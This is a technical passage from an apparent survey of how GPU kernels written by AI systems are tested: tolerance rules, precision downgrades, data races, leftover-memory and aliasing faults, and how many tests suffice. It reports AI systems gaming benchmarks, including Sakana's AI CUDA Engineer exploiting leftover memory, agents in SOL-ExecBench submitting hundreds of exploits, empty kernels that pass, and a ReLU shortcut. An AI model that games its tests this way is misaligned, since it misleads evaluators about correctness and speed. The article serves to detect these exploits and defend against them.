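where ε is the format's rounding unit and the scale reflects the size of the numbers. With ε = 2⁻²⁴ and the largest softmax output as the scale, the allowance for KernelBench's softmax task would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tensor of zeros exceeds that thousands of times over. When the developers calibrated the verifier's test for reordered sums, the threshold was 110 times the error of a correct kernel and 1/76 of the smallest error they counted as real.

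A formula for one sum can fail on kernels with many steps. Developers at the chip company AMD proposed a rule to replace a hard-coded tolerance of 100 in their tests:

rtol = f · max(u_c, u_o, K · u_acc)

Here u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs of the formats used for computing, the output and the running total. K is the length of the sum, and f is a safety factor. The absolute tolerance follows a similar formula and also scales with the largest output. With f = 1, *Beyond atol and rtol* found that this rule rejected 3% of runs of correct Liger-Kernel code but 97% of correct runs of two vLLM kernels.

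The paper's own tool, numoracle, follows the error through the whole computation and calculates a separate allowance for each output. The tester writes a reference that states where the kernel may round and in which format, but leaves the order of additions open. For each output, numoracle computes the correct value in fp64 and allows an error of

B = D + min(W, λR), with λ = √(2 ln(8M/δ))

D covers errors that may all have the same sign, such as those from approximate exponentials. W is the worst-case total of the remaining rounding errors, and R is their combined size if they vary randomly. M is the number of outputs, and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With a million outputs and δ = 10⁻⁶, λ is about 7.7.

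In the main tests, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. It detected 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed rules each detected between 59 and 83. The researchers also tuned fixed tolerances in 400 ways for the Liger-Kernel operations. The versions that kept false alarms to 1% on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50.

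This accuracy requires writing references, which were 10 to 29 lines each for Liger-Kernel. Checking the outputs typically took 83 times as long as running the kernel. Getting zero false alarms also depends on assumptions about the hardware and on a reference that lists every permitted rounding. On some inputs with extreme values, numoracle can't calculate a finite allowance and reports the result as inconclusive.

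### Fitting the allowance to correct kernels

A simpler approach is to measure the errors of a kernel that is known to be correct. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, records the largest error in each passing run of a correct kernel, measured against an fp64 reference. For each operation and number format, the new tolerance is

atol = 1.5 × (95th percentile of those largest errors)

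The study used 8,076 results from the same collection of 26 kernels as Sarkar's earlier work. The fitted tolerances were usually far tighter than the hand-picked ones. The tolerance for attention in fp16 fell by a factor of 2,184, from 0.05 to 0.0000229, while the tolerance for layer normalization in fp32 fell by a factor of 7.

| | Hand-picked tolerance | Fitted tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of seven buggy kernels flagged | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
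| Runs of correct kernels flagged | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

Most of the improvement came from softmax kernels with faulty masks, which produce small errors at many sizes. For one of them, detection in fp16 rose from 28% to 66%. Detection of the GELU kernel that omits a factor of 0.5 stayed at 96% in fp16, because its errors were already large enough to make it fail.

The false-alarm figures are probably too favorable. Sarkar fitted the tolerances and counted the false alarms on the same runs. The initial count of zero may also be due to how Sarkar chose the correct runs. Sarkar reports that the inputs included NaN and extreme values, and in the companion study such inputs made most runs of correct kernels fail.

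*Beyond atol and rtol* tested the same percentile rule on other libraries by fitting tolerances on one set of runs and applying them to later runs of correct kernels. The rule wrongly rejected 32% of the later runs for Liger-Kernel, 31% for Unsloth and 41% for vLLM. On rows of numbers close to zero, it rejected at least 90%. The reference for these comparisons was PyTorch's output in the kernel's own format, which is less accurate than Sarkar's fp64 reference, but variations on the rule still gave false-alarm rates of 23% to 54%.

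A fitted tolerance can also be too loose at a new size. Sarkar's value for softmax in fp16 is 0.0000229, 874 times as strict as the old one, but it would still accept a tensor of zeros on KernelBench's rows of 393,216 numbers. Sarkar suggests adding a term that grows with the size of the output. Fitting also requires a known-correct kernel for every operation, which a tester may not have for a new operation, while a calculated bound requires only a description of the operation.

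### Wrong kernels that no tolerance can reject

*Beyond atol and rtol* states as a proposition that any test that accepts every correct output must also accept a wrong kernel on any input where a correct kernel could produce the same output. The simplest case is the ReLU shortcut, which matches the reference exactly on positive inputs and so passes on them even with a tolerance of zero.

The proposition also covers errors smaller than legitimate rounding. If a normalization kernel misplaces the small constant that belongs under its square root, the output typically changes by about one part in a million, while a single bf16 rounding can change it by four parts in a thousand. The same mistake changes the output by orders of magnitude on rows whose mean square is close to the constant, and numoracle detected it every time on those rows.

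Sometimes the tester needs to check individual values as well as their average. Two faults planted in a kernel for cross-entropy, a standard training loss, changed the losses of individual rows but changed their average too little for numoracle to detect. It detected both faults when the kernel returned the loss for each row.

Averaging helps Kimi K2.6's hinge-loss kernel pass in the same way. Its error of about 0.00001 passes both relative-error tests and the √N rule, which allows about 0.008 for an average of a billion terms. A tolerance would have to be tighter than 0.00001 to reject the kernel, and even then the size of the error would depend on the random labels.

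Changing the tolerance does not help tests catch a kernel that mishandles NaN if the inputs contain no NaNs, or one that fails only on some runs. Testers can look for these faults with checks that need no tolerance, such as running the kernel twice on the same input and requiring bit-identical outputs.

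## Computing in lower precision than the reference

A loose tolerance also lets a kernel compute in lower precision than the reference. The kernel converts its fp32 inputs to TF32, bf16 or fp16, does the computation in that format, and returns the result as fp32. The output has the expected data type, so only small errors in its values reveal the change. An undeclared change like this is called a *precision downgrade*.

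Kernels compute in lower precision for speed. An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second multiplying half-precision matrices on its Tensor Cores, and about 60 trillion per second in everything else, according to Hazy Research (2024). TF32 runs at half the peak speed of the 16-bit formats. Multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, which Stanford Scaling Intelligence calculates would take at least 0.138 milliseconds in bf16. At 60 trillion operations per second, the same multiplication would take about 2.3 milliseconds.

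A 16-bit number also takes half as long to move to or from memory as an fp32 number. A kernel that receives fp32 inputs gets only part of this benefit because it must read all 32 bits at least once. It can save memory traffic by keeping intermediate results in 16 bits or converting a network's weights in advance.

### Where a kernel loses digits

Each number in a matrix product is a sum of products, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, and a kernel can lose precision at several points while computing it. Converting the inputs to fp16 rounds each one to 11 significant binary digits. The product of two such numbers has at most 22 digits, so fp32, which has 24, can hold it exactly. The running total, or *accumulator*, accumulates rounding error as the sum grows. Finally, the kernel may round the output to 16 bits before converting it back to fp32.

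The Tensor Cores in NVIDIA's A100 multiply fp16 inputs and add the products in fp32, according to the slides for Stanford CS348K (2026), a course on visual computing systems. Programmers can also choose an fp16 accumulator, which takes up less space on the chip.

Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 ones, one at a time, in fp16. The format can hold every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones from there to 4,096. The total climbs correctly to 2,048. The next result should be 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. In a tie, the hardware picks the number whose last stored bit is 0, a rule that NVIDIA's *Half Precision Conversion and Data Movement* also gives for converting fp32 to fp16. Here that number is 2,048, so the total doesn't change on this or any later addition, and the kernel returns 2,048 instead of 4,096. In bf16, the total would stop at 256.

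Almost any test would catch an error that large, but short sums don't produce one. The sum of 64 random numbers between 0 and 1 is about 32. An fp16 accumulator is typically off by about 0.03, while a tolerance of 10⁻² allows an error of 0.33.

Longer sums reveal more, depending on the signs of the inputs. This table gives calculated typical errors for a sum of 4,096 products, added one at a time, as a fraction of the output's typical size:

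| Arithmetic | Inputs between 0 and 1 | Normally distributed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 throughout | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| fp16 inputs, fp32 accumulator | 0.000005 | 0.0003 |
| bf16 inputs, fp32 accumulator | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| fp16 inputs and accumulator | 0.07 | 0.009 |

On positive inputs, a kernel that rounds every input to fp16 would pass easily even at KernelBench's current fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴. On inputs with mixed signs, cancellation makes its relative error more than 50 times as large. A kernel that accumulates in fp16 does worse on positive inputs than on mixed-sign ones, because the running total soon becomes so large that fp16 rounds away much of each new product.

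TF32 can behave differently from fp16, although both formats have 11 significant bits. If the Tensor Cores truncate the inputs instead of rounding them, the sum in the first column is too low by about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ of its value. An error of that size fails at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but passes at the 10⁻³ that Zhang and colleagues use.

### Whether lower precision is an error

People disagree about whether a kernel may use lower precision than its reference, partly because "fp32" doesn't always mean fp32 arithmetic in PyTorch. By default, PyTorch uses the lower-precision TF32 format for convolutions on recent NVIDIA GPUs, but not for matrix products. Many users add the one line of code that enables TF32 for matrix products too.

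Large models also commonly run in even lower precision. NVIDIA describes a reinforcement learning recipe that runs linear layers in FP8, an 8-bit format with twice the peak speed of bf16, and runs attention and normalization in bf16. A reference may therefore use fp32 because it is convenient for writing down the task, even if the task doesn't need that precision.

One view is that a kernel may use any number format that keeps its error within the tolerance. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, a May 2025 blog post from Scaling Intelligence Lab, says that lower-precision solutions are valid in KernelBench because its tolerance is 10⁻².

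*The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a system for improving code with language models, tightened the tolerance to 10⁻⁴ but still allowed mixed precision. The paper says that 10⁻⁴ matches fp16's machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger fp16 number, but that gap is about 10⁻³. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a kernel can often round its inputs to fp16 and still pass, but it would usually fail if it rounded its outputs to fp16.

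The case against undeclared downgrades is that some users need the extra precision. A user who leaves TF32 off for matrix products may be running a computation with heavy cancellation, and a replacement kernel that uses fp16 could ruin the results without warning. Fp16 also turns numbers of 65,520 or more into infinity, which tests on small inputs won't reveal.

Declaring each kernel's precision would settle much of this dispute. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* judges each kernel by its declared precision, so a kernel declared as fp16 doesn't have to match fp32 accuracy. Users can then decide whether fp16 is good enough and compare the kernel's speed with that of an fp16 reference. Without a declaration, they may credit the code for a speedup that comes from the number format.

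### Timing PyTorch with TF32

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of KernelBench's reported speedup depends on comparing kernels with a slow fp32 baseline. They turned on TF32 for PyTorch and compared the same kernels with this faster baseline. On Level 2, whose tasks are short sequences of operations, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests at four scales lowered it further to 0.85. Across all levels, the two changes together lowered the average from 1.43 to 0.88, so the kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

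The new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 problems, 37 of them at Level 2. It had little effect on activation functions, normalizations and losses, because TF32 speeds up only matrix products and convolutions.

The comparison doesn't show that all the affected kernels used TF32. One task multiplies matrices and then applies four more operations. GPT-5.5's kernel called cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, for the multiplication and fused the other four operations. It ran at 0.21 times the speed of the TF32 baseline.

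The kernel may have been almost five times slower than PyTorch because its matrix product ran in ordinary fp32 while the baseline's ran in TF32. This is likelier than the paper's explanation, that the matrix product dominated the running time and fusion saved too little to matter, because that would give a speedup near 1. The paper also acknowledges that the new baseline penalizes models that leave operations to cuBLAS. If the difference in precision caused the slowdown, some of the drop reflects kernels that kept full precision and lost to a less precise baseline.

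The researchers also ran a comparison in bf16, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. They asked the models for new kernels optimized for bf16 and converted the references and inputs to that format. GPT-5.5's average speedup was 1.63 at Level 2, 1.12 on complete networks and 0.90 on single operations. On the task with five operations, its speedup rose from 0.21 to 1.70.

Zhang and colleagues explain that bf16 matrix products take about half as long as TF32 ones, so moving intermediate results through memory takes a larger share of the total time. Fusing the operations avoids much of that movement, so it helps more in bf16.

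These results show that GPT-5.5 can beat PyTorch when both use the same fast format. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the average covers only solved problems, and at Level 2 GPT-5.5 solved 99% of problems in fp32 but only 84.5% in bf16.

### A convolution that switched to fp16

A post from the Scaling Intelligence Lab documents a downgrade in precision step by step. The lab's search program prompted OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for ideas, turned them into code, and kept the fastest kernels as starting points for the next round. One task was an fp32 convolution that PyTorch ran in 1.41 milliseconds.

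In round 2, the search moved the convolution to the Tensor Cores in fp16, and the time fell from 7.54 to 3.46 milliseconds. At some point it also adopted a *hi/lo decomposition*, which represents each fp32 number as the sum of two fp16 numbers. For example, the nearest fp16 number to 0.1 is about 0.0999756. A second fp16 number can store most of the missing 0.0000244, which reduces the error about a thousandfold. To multiply two numbers split this way, a kernel can add three products:

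a · b ≈ a_hi · b_hi + a_hi · b_lo + a_lo · b_hi

The last product, a_lo · b_lo, is usually too small to matter. This method is nearly as accurate as fp32 but takes about three times as many multiplications as plain fp16.

The idea for round 11 was to remove the decomposition "if the resulting accuracy is acceptable". The final kernel, in round 13, ran in 0.795 milliseconds, which the lab reported as 179.9% of the speed of PyTorch's fp32 convolution. The published code rounds the inputs and weights to fp16 and accumulates in fp32.

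Each output of this convolution is a sum of only 363 products. With random inputs and PyTorch's default starting weights, the calculated typical error from rounding to fp16 is between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The old tolerance was at least 0.01, so this downgrade was never at risk of failing. It probably would have failed with a tolerance of 0.0001.

The lab disclosed the change in its log and code, so readers could find it without a special test. The comparison may also be fairer than it appears from the label "FP32". Unless the lab changed PyTorch's default, the reference convolution used TF32, which has as many significant digits as fp16.

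The same search did much worse when the reference was already in fp16, reaching 52% of PyTorch's speed on a matrix product and 9% on attention. The lab notes that recent hardware and software are often less optimized for fp32, which may make fp32 references easier to beat.

### Undeclared downgrades in SOL-ExecBench

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of undeclared downgrades. It is an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from real AI models. The main data type is bf16 in 107 problems and fp32 in 79. Another 34 use FP8 or NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 16 numbers has its own scale factor.

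The researchers ran a system of AI agents on every problem to produce fast baselines. They rejected 589 of its submissions, or 14.5%, for exploiting the test. The most common exploit was a precision downgrade, which accounted for 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. In the paper's example, an agent solves an fp32 problem in fp16 and converts the result back to fp32. If all 259 came from fp32 problems, and every problem received the same number of submissions, about 19% of the submissions to fp32 problems would be precision downgrades.

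Run-time checks and a language model that read the code were used together to flag the 589 submissions. The paper lists tighter tolerances as the defense against downgrades but doesn't report how many of the 259 failed on tolerance and how many the language model caught. For bf16 and fp32 problems, Lin and colleagues ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measured the absolute tolerance it needed, and added 25%. Each problem also has a minimum share of output numbers that must be within the tolerance, so a few can exceed it.

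The benchmark permits lower precision if the input and output types match and the result meets the tight tolerance. The 259 kernels therefore may not include every kernel that used lower precision.

In the FP8 and NVFP4 problems, low precision is part of the task, and the kernel has to use it correctly, which can be difficult. In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five kernel-writing systems six tasks that required converting numbers to 4-bit or 8-bit integers. None of the 30 attempts was correct, although many compiled.

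A kernel for a low-precision task has to choose a scale factor that fits the data. If the largest number in a block is 127, steps of 1 cover the range from −127 to 127 in 8 bits, but a value of 0.4 rounds to 0. *KernelBenchX* tests for problems like this by multiplying a random 0.1% of the inputs by 50. Its code checker also requires explicit conversions and scale calculations, but a kernel can include these and still get them wrong. The paper reports no cases of kernels lowering precision without declaring it.

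### Measuring the precision a kernel delivers

A tester can estimate how many digits of precision a kernel kept by comparing its output with an fp64 result. For example, a kernel declared as fp32 should have a relative error of about 0.000001 on a sum of 4,096 products with mixed signs. An error of 0.0003 would suggest that the kernel rounded its inputs to fp16 or TF32.

If PyTorch computed its output in TF32, comparing against that output could mislead the tester, because a kernel with the same TF32 errors might match it more closely than one that used fp32.

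For kernels declared as fp16 or bf16, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* rounds the inputs to the declared format and then computes the reference in fp32. The comparison therefore doesn't count this permitted rounding as an error.

This test can miss a downgrade if the inputs are all positive. In the earlier table, rounding such inputs to fp16 raises the error only from 0.000001 to 0.000005, and a true fp32 kernel can have an error that large when it adds about 100,000 positive numbers in a single running sum. The test can't detect input rounding with inputs such as small whole numbers, because fp16 can hold them exactly.

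A long sum of ones exposes an fp16 accumulator but not rounded inputs. The verifier has a separate test that supplies fp16 inputs and checks whether the kernel keeps an fp32 total. Of the audited kernels, 13.8% failed it. The test detects an fp16 accumulator only in sums of at least 2,048 terms.

The order of additions also matters. If a kernel splits 4,096 ones into 64 groups of 64, each subtotal is 64, and adding the subtotals gives exactly 4,096 even in fp16. The kernel would still make errors on less regular numbers, so a tester should also use long sums of random positive values.

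### Inspecting the code

Reading the code can reveal a drop in precision that the test inputs don't expose. *Static Kernel Code Checker*, by the GitHub contributor simonguozirui (2025), adds an optional tool to KernelBench that searches source code for suspicious text patterns, including signs of lower precision. According to the description, its list of patterns is "by no means complete" and doesn't replace run-time tests.

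A text search can also flag correct code. The hi/lo decomposition contains the same conversions to fp16 as a plain downgrade but keeps nearly all the digits. A search also can't find operations inside precompiled machine code, which Lin and colleagues saw some submissions store as text and load at run time.

Inspecting the compiled instructions avoids some of these problems. NVIDIA's disassembler lists the instructions in a compiled GPU program, and their names include the number formats. On an A100, for example, HMMA.16816.F32 multiplies fp16 matrices and accumulates in fp32, while HMMA.16816.F16 accumulates in fp16. Instructions that use TF32 are labeled separately.

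The instruction list doesn't show which instructions ran on a given input, so a kernel with several paths may contain fp16 code that the tester never triggers. If the kernel calls cuBLAS, the matrix instructions are in the library, and the tester needs a profiler to see which library kernel ran. The list also doesn't show how much accuracy was lost, because a hi/lo kernel uses the same Tensor Core instructions as a plain fp16 one.

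Speed can help a tester decide which kernels to inspect. Ordinary fp32 arithmetic needs about 2.3 milliseconds to multiply two 4096-by-4096 matrices on an H100. A kernel declared as fp32 that finishes in 1 millisecond must have used the Tensor Cores, skipped some of the work or found a method with fewer operations. A hi/lo kernel could reach that speed legitimately, since the minimum time for its three half-precision products is 0.42 milliseconds in total. A badly written fp16 kernel might take 3 milliseconds, so this check would miss it.

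## Errors that a single run does not reveal

Some faulty kernels give the right output on one run and the wrong output on the next, even with the same input. Others give the right output only because of what happened to be in memory. KernelBench runs each candidate kernel once on each of five inputs, which rarely exposes either kind of fault.

### Two threads adding to one total

Suppose thread A has to add 3 to a total and thread B has to add 5. Each thread reads the total, adds its number, and writes the result back. If B reads the total before A has written, A's contribution disappears:

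| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Total in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Writes 3 | | 3 |
| 4 | | Writes 5 | 5 |

The total should be 8. This is a *data race*, which occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program fixes the order. If A happens to finish before B starts, the total is correct.

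A programmer can prevent this race with an *atomic addition*, which reads, adds and writes in one uninterruptible step. Other races need a *barrier*, a point where threads wait for each other. GPU threads run in groups of 32 called *warps*, and several warps make up a *block*. A barrier within a block takes little time, but coordinating separate blocks requires atomic operations or a barrier across the whole GPU.

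Some races also depend on the input. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-optimized kernel that copies gradients out of a cache and sets each cache entry to zero after reading it. If two positions in a sequence refer to the same entry, one block can clear it before another reads it, so the second block copies zeros. A test in which every position has its own entry can't trigger this error, however many times it runs.

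### Answers left over in memory

A kernel that computes nothing can pass if its output memory already contains the answer. PyTorch reuses freed GPU memory without erasing it. Suppose the reference multiplies two lower-triangular matrices and then sets everything above the diagonal to zero. The product is already lower-triangular, so the intermediate result equals the final answer. PyTorch frees the intermediate result, and if the candidate then requests an output tensor of the same size, it may get that memory and can return it unchanged.

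Zhu and colleagues point out that empty kernels could pass KernelBench because it ran the reference before the candidate. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists empty kernels among the common ways models have exploited the benchmark.

An empty kernel can also pass without relying on leftover memory. *RESOLVE* identifies two empty kernels that passed KernelBench's tests, one for ELU, which changes only negative numbers, and one for hardtanh, which limits numbers to between −1 and 1. The paper doesn't explain how they passed. If these tasks draw inputs between 0 and 1, as the ReLU task does, both functions return their input unchanged, so code that launches an empty kernel and returns the input tensor would pass.

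### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of leftover memory involved the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used several language models to write kernels and improve them over many rounds. The announcement claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch for common operations. The accompanying paper reported a median speedup of only 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks where the system matched or beat PyTorch, though the speedup exceeded 50 times on a few.

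Outside users soon tested the published kernels. One of them, @main_horse on Twitter, ran a kernel and its PyTorch reference in both orders, and the kernel gave the right answer only when the reference had run first.

Sakana AI credited @main_horse and issued a correction, which Halfacree (2025) reproduces in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The correction acknowledges that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologized, said it had strengthened its tests, and promised a revised paper. It had already known about a similar problem, having thrown out some early results that reused output from an earlier PyTorch run.

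Neither the statement nor the corrected paper gives a count of the cases in which the exploit avoided the correctness check. The statement refers to "a number of cases", and the corrected paper refers to "a small percentage of cases".

Leftover memory probably doesn't explain the largest speedups in the paper. The two highest speedups for fused 3D convolutions, both above 80x, appear to come from tasks with constant outputs, and the speedup for multiplying by a diagonal matrix came from a wasteful reference implementation. Running the candidate before the reference would not have changed these results.

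Lange and colleagues published the revised work in September 2025, along with the stricter benchmark robust-kbench. They report speedups of up to 2.5x for forward passes (computing a network's output) and smaller ones for gradients. The company's original announcement page now shows the revised paper's abstract.

The new system also asks language models to look for errors before it runs a kernel. The models judged memory access correctly for 80% of 30 kernels, half of which were faulty. This check can save GPU time, but it is too unreliable to replace a test.

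### Keeping the answer out of memory

Running the candidate before the reference removes the most obvious source of leftover answers in memory. It works less well when the check has several rounds, because memory may still hold the reference's result from the previous round. That result was computed from a different input, so it usually fails the check, but it can pass if the task is to compute a loss or an average that barely changes between random inputs.

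Running the candidate in a separate process gives better protection. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* rechecked every claimed speedup in an isolated process. Even then, new memory often contains zeros, and a tensor of zeros passes on tasks whose correct output values are close to zero.

A tester can detect unwritten outputs by filling memory with NaN before the candidate runs. One way is to create tensors of the output's size, fill them with NaN and free them, so that PyTorch is likely to reuse their memory for the candidate's output. Any entry the kernel doesn't write is then NaN, which torch.allclose rejects by default. This method doesn't work if the candidate gets different memory, or if it reads a NaN and turns it into an ordinary number. For example, CUDA's maximum function returns 0 when given 0 and NaN. Integer tensors can't hold NaN, so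 the tester has to fill them with an implausible number instead.

*KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes Triton kernels, tests whether the kernel contributes to the output. It runs the program normally, then runs it again with the kernel replaced by a function that does nothing. If the output is the same, the kernel wasn't needed. The tester has to keep the first output in memory during the second run. Otherwise, the program could receive the same memory again and return the old answer, and a kernel that was needed would fail the test.

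### One output buffer for every call

A kernel can also write a correct answer and then overwrite it later. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a matrix-product kernel that returned the same storage on every call:

```
y1 = product(a1, b1)   # correct
y2 = product(a2, b2)   # correct, but y1 now holds this result too
```

This is called *aliasing*, because y1 and y2 are two names for the same memory. KernelBench's check compares each output before it calls the kernel again, so it accepted this kernel at both the old and the current tolerances. A program that needs both products would use the second one twice without raising an error.

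The paper attributes the kernel's recorded speedup of 4.04 entirely to the aliasing, but doesn't explain how reusing the storage saved so much time. PyTorch can usually supply a new buffer within microseconds, so avoiding that step alone would make a large multiplication only slightly faster. The saving would be much bigger if the kernel also kept the old result and skipped the multiplication when a timing test repeated the same inputs.

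Of the 2,638 accepted kernels in this audit, 25 reused the same output buffer across calls. To detect this, a tester can save a copy of the first output, call the kernel on a different input, and check that the first output still matches the copy. Calling the kernel twice on the same input wouldn't reveal the error, because the second call would write the same values to the buffer.

### More shared memory than the chip has

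The threads in a block share a small, fast memory, and a kernel that needs too much of it should fail to start. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), a company blog post, describes one that appeared to run anyway. Wafer's AI agent wrote the kernel for an AMD MI300X, which allows 65,536 bytes of shared memory per block. The kernel's row of 16,384 fp32 numbers needed all 65,536 bytes, so its two additional 128-byte arrays put it 256 bytes over the limit.

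The version of AMD's software that Wafer was using reported no error. The kernel returned after 0.020 milliseconds, for a claimed speedup of 104.89 times, and its output was garbage. The task ends with a softmax over 16,384 numbers, so the correct outputs average about 0.00006, and the check's absolute tolerance was 0.001, about 16 times that average.

Wafer investigated because the speed looked impossible. It was about 20 times the chip's peak for fp32 arithmetic, not roughly 1,000 times as the blog says. The measured time was also too short for the kernel to have read all the layer's weights, which total about a gigabyte and need about 0.2 milliseconds to read on the MI300X. The kernel may not have run at all.

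Wafer then added a check that runs each kernel several times on the same input and requires bit-identical outputs. The check catches this kernel because the garbage changes between runs. If the memory had contained zeros every time, the outputs would have matched and still been within the tolerance. A newer version of AMD's software blocks the kernel from launching, which is a more dependable defense against this fault.

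### How many repeats are enough

*AutoKernel* (2026), a system for optimizing kernels, requires three runs to produce identical outputs, and *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* requires five runs to do so.

A few repeats can easily miss a rare race condition. If a race corrupts one run in 100, five runs will all be correct with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%, but a service that runs the kernel a million times would get about 10,000 wrong results. If runs are independent, a tester would need about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the error. Runs often aren't independent, because the same kernel on the same idle GPU tends to follow similar timing.

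*RESOLVE* makes races more likely to appear by delaying some memory accesses, which changes the order in which threads reach the same location. Because random delays took hours per kernel in early trials, the tool first records which addresses each thread uses, then delays accesses only where two threads could conflict. It found no possible conflict in 41 of 100 KernelBench kernels, so those needed no delays. The median test took 88 seconds.

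The researchers evaluated this method by having an AI agent add synchronization faults to the kernels, for example by deleting a barrier or making several threads write to the same place. Of 143 faulty kernels, the tool flagged 92:

| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Caught by plain repeats | 90 |
| Caught only with delays | 2 |
| Missed: the race never changes the final output | 28 |
| Missed: the conflict is inside one warp | 20 |
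| Missed: the faulty code never runs | 3 |

Plain repeats did very well here, but deleting a barrier often causes frequent, obvious errors, and races that remain in working software are likely to be rarer. The researchers also tested *mega-kernels*, which run an entire model in one launch, and found four issues, two of which appeared only with delays. The tool can't delay individual threads within a warp or expose a conflict between blocks that never run at the same time.

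### Correct kernels that vary

Requiring identical bits also rejects some correct kernels. Atomic additions never lose a contribution, but they can happen in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding.

*RESOLVE* accepts this drawback because only one of its 100 kernels used floating-point atomic additions. One model wrote all 100, so the share could be higher in kernels from other models. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* counts any variation between runs as an error, however small, so some of the 4.9% of kernels that it found to be nondeterministic may only reorder their additions.

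For sums and matrix products, a tester can distinguish a real fault from harmless variation in the order of additions by using small whole numbers as inputs. As long as every partial sum stays below 2²⁴, fp32 additions are exact and their order doesn't matter, so any variation in the output points to a real fault. For other operations, the developer can state in advance whether the output may vary. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposed language for specifying kernels, includes a category for this. Testers also have to reset the random seed before each run of a kernel that uses random numbers, such as one with dropout.

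### Race detectors

A race detector looks for conflicting memory accesses themselves, so it can report a race even when the output is correct. Chatterjee and colleagues compare three detectors on a benchmark of 23 planted races and four race-free programs:

| Detector | Races within one kernel (14) | Races with other kernels, GPUs or the CPU (9) | False alarms (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGUARD | 1 | 0 | 2 |
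| NVIDIA Compute Sanitizer | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperCollider | 13 | 7 | 0 |

SuperCollider's developers also designed the benchmark, so it may favor their tool. SuperCollider needs access to the compiler, while Compute Sanitizer works on existing programs. But Compute Sanitizer checks only shared memory for races, so it misses the cache-clearing race, which happens in the GPU's main memory.

Detectors can also flag races that do no harm. *LARK* (2026), a system that verifies kernels with the proof assistant Lean, rejected a softmax kernel from the llm.c library in which one thread reads a number while another may be writing it. The kernel then discards the number, so the race can't affect the output. A developer might still want to fix the race, since a later edit could make the kernel use the number.

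All three detectors examine only what happens during a run. Even a perfect detector would miss the race in the cache-clearing kernel if every cache position in the test were different. Ruling out the race for all inputs requires a proof, or a rule that cache positions never repeat.

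## What passing a finite set of tests establishes

Repeating a test on one input shows whether a kernel gives the same answer each time. Passing on different random inputs gives some evidence about untried inputs from the same distribution.

If a candidate fails on a share p of the test distribution, one random input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. KernelBench uses five inputs, so a kernel that fails on 10% of the distribution passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and one that fails on half of it passes with probability 0.5⁵, or 3%.

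### From five passes to 299

After n passes, a tester can rule out any p so large that the kernel would have passed all n tests less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests passed | Failure share still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For large n, the limit is about 3/n. Running more tests takes little time. If the reference takes 15 milliseconds per input and the candidate is no slower, running both on 299 inputs takes at most about nine seconds, plus the time to generate the inputs.

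The probability that a kernel is correct depends partly on how often the model writes faulty kernels, so it is not the same as the confidence level. Suppose 10% of a model's kernels each fail on a fifth of the test distribution and the rest are correct. About 33% of the faulty kernels pass five tests, so 3.5% of accepted kernels are faulty.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested each kernel on 1,000 random inputs because they found five insufficient. They don't report how many kernels passed on the first five inputs but failed on any of the other 995. When Ouyang and colleagues went from five inputs to 100, no kernel's pass or fail result changed, as one would expect if most faulty kernels failed on nearly every input.

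The 45% limit is too pessimistic for faults that a single number can trigger, because each input is a whole set of tensors. Five inputs to KernelBench's ReLU task contain about 8 billion numbers. If a kernel badly mishandles one number in a billion, the chance that the five inputs contain no such number is about one in 3,000. Five inputs provide far fewer chances to expose a fault that needs a rare pattern across a whole tensor.

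The calculation applies only to the test distribution. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut has p = 0 on inputs between 0 and 1, so it would pass a million such tests, but it fails on almost any real tensor. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs did not influence the candidate. A search that uses test results as feedback can fit kernels to the tests, and Gallego's √(k/N) bound limits how much this can inflate a score.

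### Testing every input

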